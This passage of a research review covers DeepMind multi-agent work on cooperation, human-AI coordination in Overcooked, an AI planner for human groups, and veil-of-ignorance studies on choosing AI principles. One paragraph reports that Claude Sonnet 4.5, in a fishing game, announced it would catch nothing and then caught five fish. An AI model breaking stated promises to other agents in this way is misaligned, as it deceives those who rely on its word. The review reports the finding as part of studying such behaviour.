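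The team then varied the number of agents learning together. It measured their diversity by estimating the probability that two randomly chosen agents would act differently in the same situation. Larger groups were more diverse in all four games, but this improved performance only in cooking and capture the flag. In harvesting and traffic, agents trained only with copies of themselves did just as well.

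Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, help explain why varied partners sometimes make no difference. This team, which also included Everett, created variety by giving agents different degrees of concern for others:

effective reward = own reward × cos *θ* + others' average reward × sin *θ*

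At 0° an agent is selfish, at 90° it cares only about others, and below 0° it gains from their losses. In the shared flat, Ana loses one point overall by cleaning, and Ben gains two. She is better off cleaning if 2 sin *θ* is greater than cos *θ*, which holds for angles between about 27° and 90°.

Madhushani and colleagues trained agents at −15°, 0°, 60° and 75°, and these learned different behaviour. They then trained a selfish agent to respond to these partners in three classic games. In Stag hunt, cooperating is worthwhile only if the partner cooperates too, and the agent learned to do what its partner did. In Chicken, it is best to give way to an aggressive partner and take advantage of a timid one, and the agent learned that too. In the Prisoner's dilemma, selfishness was the best response to every training partner, so the agent always acted selfishly. It had no chance to learn how to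 treat a partner that would return cooperation, because none of its training partners did.

Adapting to partners did not reliably raise scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, an agent trained with the varied partners scored 0.876 in Stag hunt, while one trained with selfish partners scored 0.856. In Chicken, the agent trained with varied partners scored lower, at 0.696 against 0.745. The small gain in Stag hunt is weak evidence because each figure comes from only three training runs.

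### When agents repair each other's machines

Bakker, Everett and colleagues (2021) found in *Modelling Cooperation in Network Games with Spatio-Temporal Complexity* that the layout of the environment can be enough to get selfish agents to cooperate, even if no one changes their rewards. Everett was also joint first author of this paper.

Four agents each run one station on a supply chain and earn a point for every item they process. After each item, the station has a 25% chance of breaking, and repairing it takes two agents. Helping with someone else's repair takes time the helper could spend earning points.

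The agents nevertheless learned to help each other. The second agent got no items if the first station was broken, so it learned to repair that station. The first agent then learned to repair the second agent's station in return, because the second had no reason to keep items coming if its own station was broken. The third and fourth agents developed a similar arrangement.

To test this, the team replaced the third agent with one that had never learned to help, and the fourth stopped helping it. Bakker and colleagues describe this as reciprocity in the strong sense of tit-for-tat. But the fourth agent's own station was broken, so it gained nothing from more items. It could have stopped for that simpler reason, without keeping track of who had helped it.

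Some changes that looked like improvements weakened cooperation. When stations could repair themselves, agents returned each other's help less often, and the group's reward didn't rise significantly. Agents learned to help each other when they were assigned to random stations, but not when each always worked at the same one. The team connected this result with the veil of ignorance.

The team also compared different supply chains. In one, the agents earned 269 points in total but got only 8.5% of items to the end, while in another they earned 234 points and got 26.1% through. A designer who wanted to deliver goods but looked only at the agents' rewards would choose the wrong chain.

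### Do these results carry over to language models?

One objection is that these worlds are tiny. The agents know almost nothing except one game, while companies now deploy language models that have learned from huge amounts of text and can talk to each other. The researchers concede much of this. Bakker and colleagues do not expect their conclusions to apply generally, and present the study as a demonstration of a method. Anthony and colleagues call Diplomacy a very abstract game and doubt that real situations could be reduced to it, but they see such games as a safe place to study how manipulation emerges and how to detect it.

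The difficulty of learning alongside others remains when the agents are language models. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) identifies non-stationary opponents, whose behavior changes over time, as one of three complications in training language models to negotiate.

Particular behaviours may not carry over to language models. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), language models played a game where a group has to contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. Some partners followed scripts that made every contribution a waste, so the best response was to give nothing. No model did that, and two kept contributing after the outcome was settled. Madhushani's selfish agents learned to adjust to their partners in two of the three classic games. These language models were more generous and adjusted less, which would make them easy to exploit.

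Results for language models can also go out of date quickly. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites GovSim, a 2024 study in which most groups of language models failed to preserve a shared resource. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) tested five newer models on a similar problem. When the agents had equal power, all five models preserved the resource every time. The resource survived less reliably when some agents had power over others.

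Another important difference is that Bachrach's agents could not go back on a deal, but language models can. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) describes a fishing game in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 announced that it would catch nothing, then caught five fish. Its stated plan was to encourage the others to catch more while keeping the lake safe. Not every broken promise was selfish. In another case, it announced two and caught none to protect the lake. A system that relies on agents' promises would need some way to enforce them, which the team-formation games provided automatically.

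The evidence that changing the rules can improve cooperation is stronger. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) let groups of language models elect leaders while managing a shared resource. Joel Leibo, who also worked on the supply-chain study, was a co-author. Elected leadership raised the groups' welfare scores by 55.4% and their survival time by 128.6%. This supports Bakker's approach of testing rules in simulation, but a designer would still have to test each rule on the models it will apply to.

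## How did Everett's work test AI agents and AI principles with people?

The agents described so far mostly interacted with other agents. In four of Everett's DeepMind papers, people cooked alongside an agent, showed it a route, took its advice on whom to deal with, or chose the principle an AI assistant would follow.

### Fictitious Co-Play

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), Strouse, McKee and colleagues wanted to build an agent that could work with people it had never met, without training it on recordings of people. The paper lists Everett, its last author, and DJ Strouse, its first, as equal contributors.

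Their method, Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), prepares an agent for strangers who follow a different convention, such as passing on the left in a corridor, or who are bad at the task. The team first trained 32 agents separately in self-play. These differed only in the random numbers used to set up their networks, but that can be enough for agents to settle on different conventions. The team saved a copy of each agent before any training, when it earned half its final reward, and at the end of training. This gave 96 partners ranging from untrained to expert, and the weaker ones required no extra training.

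A new agent then learned a best response to the whole pool. The partners had stopped learning, so the new agent had to adapt to them. Keeping the partners fixed also removed non-stationarity from the second stage.

The test was a version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three tomatoes in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, fetch a dish and deliver the soup, and both get the same reward. In one of the five kitchens, the cooks block each other unless they walk around a ring in the same direction. In another, a wall separates them and one has to pass everything to the other.

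The team compared FCP with self-play, population play (in which 32 agents learn together) and behavioural cloning play (which trains an agent alongside a model that imitates recorded human games). *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) had introduced this Overcooked test. In that paper, agents trained without human data did very well when paired with themselves and much worse when paired with a model of a human player.

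FCP beat all three alternatives when the partner was an unfamiliar agent. With a model of human play, it averaged 10.6 deliveries per game, but only 4.7 when the team trained it with just the 32 experts. With an untrained partner, the same change cut the average from 8.6 to 1.0. The number of self-play agents mattered less. Training with 12 partners of mixed skill, made up of four self-play agents and their earlier versions, still produced 8.4 deliveries with the human model, more than training with the 32 experts did.

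### Cooking with 114 people

The team recruited 114 people online in the United States. Each played 20 one-minute games with partners and kitchens in shuffled order, earned 10 cents per dish, and said after every second game which of the last two partners they preferred.

People delivered more dishes with FCP agents than with any other agents. For each comparison, *p* was below 0.001, where *p* is the probability of a difference at least this large if the methods were equally good. Participants' preferences are weaker evidence: they clearly preferred FCP to self-play, but their preference for it over behavioural cloning play was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.047, against a conventional threshold of 0.05), and in two kitchens they sometimes preferred other agents.

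Scores also did not always reflect people's preferences. People delivered about as many dishes with population play as with behavioural cloning play, but they preferred behavioural cloning play (*p* = 0.003).

FCP agents moved more than the other agents in every kitchen except the divided one, which suggests they got stuck less often. They also used both cooking pots about equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly preferred one. One participant wrote that some partners "seemed to know they needed to move around me".

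The behavioural cloning baseline used 12,000 steps of human play per kitchen, compared with 18,000 in the 2019 work. Its models of human players did better than the earlier ones in three kitchens and worse in two, so the comparison with FCP looks fair. But it shows only that FCP beat a baseline built from a modest amount of human data, and more data might have changed the result.

### What later work found about FCP

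Researchers still use the method. *ConventionPlay* (2026) calls it a standard and widely used baseline, and *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) uses it to generate 50 teammates for each layout.

Strouse and colleagues had warned that FCP could produce poor partners if the reward didn't match how people approach a task. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example. In a kitchen with both onions and tomatoes, tomato soup takes many extra moves, so all the self-play partners make onion soup. When a person who dislikes onions starts a tomato soup, the FCP agent ruins it. Adding more partners of the same kind would not help, because they would have no reason to use tomatoes either. The paper proposes including partners that follow certain preferences even when doing so lowers their reward.

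Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) questioned the test itself in *OvercookedV2*. They trained ten agents in self-play, then paired them with each other. In one kitchen, the agents scored 163 with themselves and 59 with the others. The team then repeated the training but started the games from situations that had come up when different agents played together. Each agent still trained only with itself, so the agents couldn't form shared conventions, but their scores with the others rose to 140.

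Most of the failure in that kitchen therefore came from unfamiliar situations, such as a partner with slightly different timing, rather than from clashing conventions. Unfamiliar situations explain less of the failure in the ring kitchen, where the gap between familiar and unfamiliar partners fell only from 118 points to 71.

This may also be why FCP worked. Untrained and half-trained cooks get into many odd situations, so they may have helped mainly by giving the agent more of these to practise on. That would fit the large drop when Strouse and colleagues removed them, and would make the cooking scores weaker evidence that the agent adapts to a partner's conventions.

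Gessler and colleagues then built six harder kitchens where the cooks have different information about the recipe and need to communicate. FCP agents from separate training runs averaged between 1 and 46 points together, while self-play agents typically scored 145 or more with themselves. With unfamiliar partners, FCP was still the best of the four methods in four kitchens, but it was the worst in the two where a cook has to infer the recipe from the ingredients the partner chooses. The team used a fairly small pool and thinks a larger one could help. These tests paired agents only with other agents, so how people would do with FCP in the harder kitchens is unknown.

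Several newer methods change the pool of training partners. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) trains a generative model to produce partners, using simulated agents, human data or both. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) adds adversarial training, and its human study had 40 participants. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), also with 40 participants, found that practice with varied, suboptimal partners helped agents coordinate with humans. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) combines the two kinds of variety that McKee, Everett and colleagues studied in 2021. Its 73 participants rated, among other things, whether the agent adapted to them and whether it got in their way.

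### Learning a route by following an expert

An FCP agent finishes learning before it interacts with anyone. Everett also worked on cultural transmission, where an agent learns from someone else while interacting with them. This work appeared as *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022) and then in a journal as *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023), which lists its 18 authors alphabetically.

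The agent moves around a simulated landscape with coloured spheres. It earns a point for each sphere it enters in the right repeating order and loses a point for a wrong one, but it isn't told the order. Either direction around the cycle counts, so a random guess at the order of *n* spheres is right with probability 2/(*n* − 1)!, or one in three for four spheres and one in twelve for five. For some of the training, a scripted expert visits the spheres in the right order. The agent can follow the expert, but must remember the route to keep scoring after the expert leaves.

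The team measured this with a score for cultural transmission:

CT = ½ × (*A*full − *A*solo)/*E* + ½ × (*A*half − *A*solo)/*E*

*E* is the expert's score, and the *A* terms are the agent's scores when the expert is present throughout, for the first half only, or never. Suppose the expert earns 20 points and the agent earns nothing alone. If the agent only follows, it earns 20 when the expert stays and 10 when the expert leaves halfway, so CT is 0.75. If it remembers the route, it earns 20 in both cases and CT is 1. An agent that doesn't need the expert has a CT near 0.

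In a simple world with four spheres, the agent went through all of these stages: it explored without much success, learned to follow, learned to remember, and finally learned to find the order by experiment. By then it was more efficient than the expert, which was programmed to pass through the centre of every sphere even though touching the edge was enough. An agent trained without an expert learned to avoid the spheres altogether.

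In some tests, the expert was a replay of a route that a team member had recorded. The agent could follow and recall a person's route without having trained on human data. But a recording can't react to the agent, so this was an easier test than cooking with someone.

### An AI planner for human groups

In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023) used an agent to help people cooperate. Groups of 16 people played a social dilemma for real money over 15 rounds. A player who cooperated paid 0.05 for each neighbour they were linked to, and each neighbour received 0.10. A player who defected paid nothing and still kept what others gave. With four cooperative neighbours, a player would gain 0.20 by cooperating and 0.40 by defecting.

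Before each new round, a "social planner" recommended links to make or break, and the players decided whether to accept. The planner had learned by trial and error with simulated players. The team compared it with three simpler approaches in a study of 768 people in 48 groups. Across the study, cooperation started at an average of 69.5%.

| Approach | Groups | Cooperation in the last round |
|---|---|---|
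| Links never change | 11 | 42.8% |
| Random recommendations | 13 | 57.0% |
| Group cooperators together | 11 | 61.2% |
| Learned planner | 13 | 77.7% |

Earlier researchers had mostly tried to isolate defectors. The learned planner broke links between defectors but often connected a defector to a few cooperators, especially early in the game. Defectors typically ended up in small neighbourhoods where nearly everyone else cooperated. On average, they still earned at least as much as cooperators, so the planner didn't work by making defection unprofitable. McKee and colleagues describe its approach as conciliatory.

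The planner could see the whole network and every player's last choice. An online platform might be able to see this much, but most communities could not. The researchers also chose the planner's goal. More cooperation was clearly better for the group in this game, but in other settings people may disagree about what an AI should aim for.

### Choosing an AI's principle behind the veil

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (2023), Weidinger, McKee and colleagues tested one way of choosing such a goal. They recruited 2,508 people for five online studies and kept the 2,101 who answered the comprehension questions correctly.

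Each participant joined a group of four harvesters, whose fields ranged from sparse to dense, and chose a principle for the group's AI assistant. The assistant could either help the worst-off members or collect as many trees as possible for the group by working in the dense fields. In the control condition, participants knew their own field before choosing. In the other condition, they chose behind the veil of ignorance and learned their field afterwards. Participants expected a bonus based on their harvest, although in the first study the researchers paid everyone the maximum. The researchers disclosed only in study 4 that the other three harvesters were bots.

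The results below are odds ratios. The odds of a choice are the probability of making it divided by the probability of not making it. If 75% of people behind the veil and 25% of the control group helped the worst-off, their odds would be 3 and one third. The odds ratio would then be 9, although the share of people who helped would be only three times as large behind the veil.

| Study | What changed | People analysed | Odds ratio for helping the worst-off | *P* |
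|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic version | 209 | 9.3 | .003 |
| 2 | Larger sample | 776 | 2.6 | .002 |
| 3 | Real-time harvesting game | 707 | 2.2 | .036 |
| 4 | People knew the others were bots | 213 | 4.5 | .049 |
| 5 | Neutral labels for the principles | 196 | No significant effect | .21 |

The first result is probably too high. Its 95% confidence interval, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 2.7 to 37.6, and the effects in the two large studies were much smaller. An odds ratio of 2.6 is still substantial, since it would raise support from 50% to 72%.

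Everett is the third of eight authors, after Laura Weidinger and Kevin McKee, who share first authorship. Everett's specific contributions to the study are unconfirmed, but the real-time game is a plausible guess, because it used the same software as the cooking experiment and Everett had worked with harvesting games since the World Agent.

### Did the wording matter?

In studies 1, 2 and 4, participants chose between the principles after seeing charts of the outcomes along with verbal descriptions. Study 3 replaced the charts with videos of the assistant following each principle. As described, one principle had the assistant help whichever players were "most disadvantaged" when the round began, and the other had it gather as many trees as it could. Study 5 used charts again but called the principles "Principle A" and "Principle B", and the effect was no longer significant.

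Gabriel and McKee (2023) wrote in DeepMind's own announcement, *How can we build human values into AI?*, that the pattern appeared in all five variations, and Dolan (2023) repeated the claim in *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the “veil of ignorance”*. The journal article correctly treats study 5 as an exception. A nonsignificant result from 196 people doesn't prove that the effect was zero, but it doesn't support the claim that the effect held.

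Weidinger and colleagues suggest that people need a description in words before they reason morally about a choice. A less flattering possibility is that the word "disadvantaged" led people to pick the answer that seemed respectable. This alone can't explain the results of studies 1 to 4, because the control group read the same words. The wording would have to influence people more when they didn't know their own field, which is believable because they had less reason to resist it.

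Study 5 also complicates the proposed explanation, because people behind the veil still mentioned fairness more often when they explained their choices (odds ratio 2.4), even though the choices weren't significantly different. A useful next study would describe both principles fully but in neutral words, for example as helping the two sparsest fields or the two densest.

For anyone using this method to choose real AI principles, whoever writes the descriptions may have considerable influence over the result.

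### Did people keep their choices?

Rawls expected people who chose principles behind the veil to stand by them after learning their position. To test this, the researchers assigned each participant a field for another round and asked which principle they would choose now. The important cases were participants whose first choice had helped them but no longer would.

In studies 1 to 3, these people were more likely to repeat their choice if they had first made it behind the veil, with odds ratios of 8.6, 3.8 and 3.3. Studies 4 and 5 found no significant difference. In study 2, 66% of the veil group stuck with helping the worst-off against their own interest, compared with 30% of the control group. For those who had chosen the largest total harvest, the figures were 29% and 33%, so the veil seems to have strengthened people's commitment to helping the worst-off rather than to whichever principle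 they had chosen.

The extra round was hypothetical, so participants lost no money by sticking to a principle. Study 3 also excluded 421 of its 707 participants from this test because their harvests didn't follow the expected ranking of the fields. The result suggests the choices were fairly stable, but a round with real money at stake would be a better test.

### Fairness or fear of a bad field?

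The economist John Harsanyi disagreed with Rawls about what people would choose behind the veil. Suppose the four fields yield 4, 8, 16 and 20 trees. The assistant can add 4 trees to each of the two sparse fields, for harvests of 8, 12, 16 and 20, or 8 to each of the two dense ones, for harvests of 4, 8, 24 and 28.

Rawls would prefer the first option because its worst position gets 8 trees instead of 4. Harsanyi would prefer the second because each position is equally likely and the average is 16 trees instead of 14. Most of Weidinger's participants behind the veil chose to help the worst-off, which counts against Harsanyi's prediction about behaviour but doesn't settle which principle is right.

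People could also have made that choice to avoid the risk of being stuck with 4 trees. In study 1, attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while whether people mentioned fairness accounted for 51.2%. Political orientation accounted for 2.5% or less. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that fairness mattered more than risk.

That comparison probably exaggerates the difference. The risk measure came from a questionnaire, but the fairness measure came from people's explanations of the choice they had just made. Someone who has just helped the disadvantaged will naturally call the choice fair, whatever their motive. In Study 4, participants also knew that the others were bots with no welfare to protect, yet the veil still made them more likely to help the worst-off. Caution explains this more easily than fairness does. But fairness still predicted choices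 better than risk did, at 29.8% against 8.9%, so people may have been applying a habit of fairness where it had no real purpose.

The philosopher Lara Buchak combines the two ideas. *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* (2025) explains that people in Buchak's version consider both their chances of being in any position and their attitudes to risk, which leads to a principle that weights people's interests by their rank. If the weights were 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 from worst-off to best-off, helping the sparse fields would score 12.0 and helping the dense ones 11.6. Buchak's rule would then recommend the same choice as Rawls's, so an experiment with only these two options couldn't distinguish between the rules.

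Weidinger and colleagues want future studies to offer more principles, including one that combines a guaranteed minimum with a high total, which some participants in earlier veil experiments favoured. They also suggest testing other uses of AI, such as healthcare, and cases where one person owns the system. In *Who Should Make the Rules That Govern AI?* (Nautilus, 2023), Weidinger and Iason Gabriel call the work a proof of concept with a relatively small number of online participants in the United Kingdom, and say that setting principles for AI also requires democratically legitimate processes. No direct replication appears to have been published, so it is uncertain whether the effect would hold in other countries, or with a principle that affects people's lives for longer than a short game.
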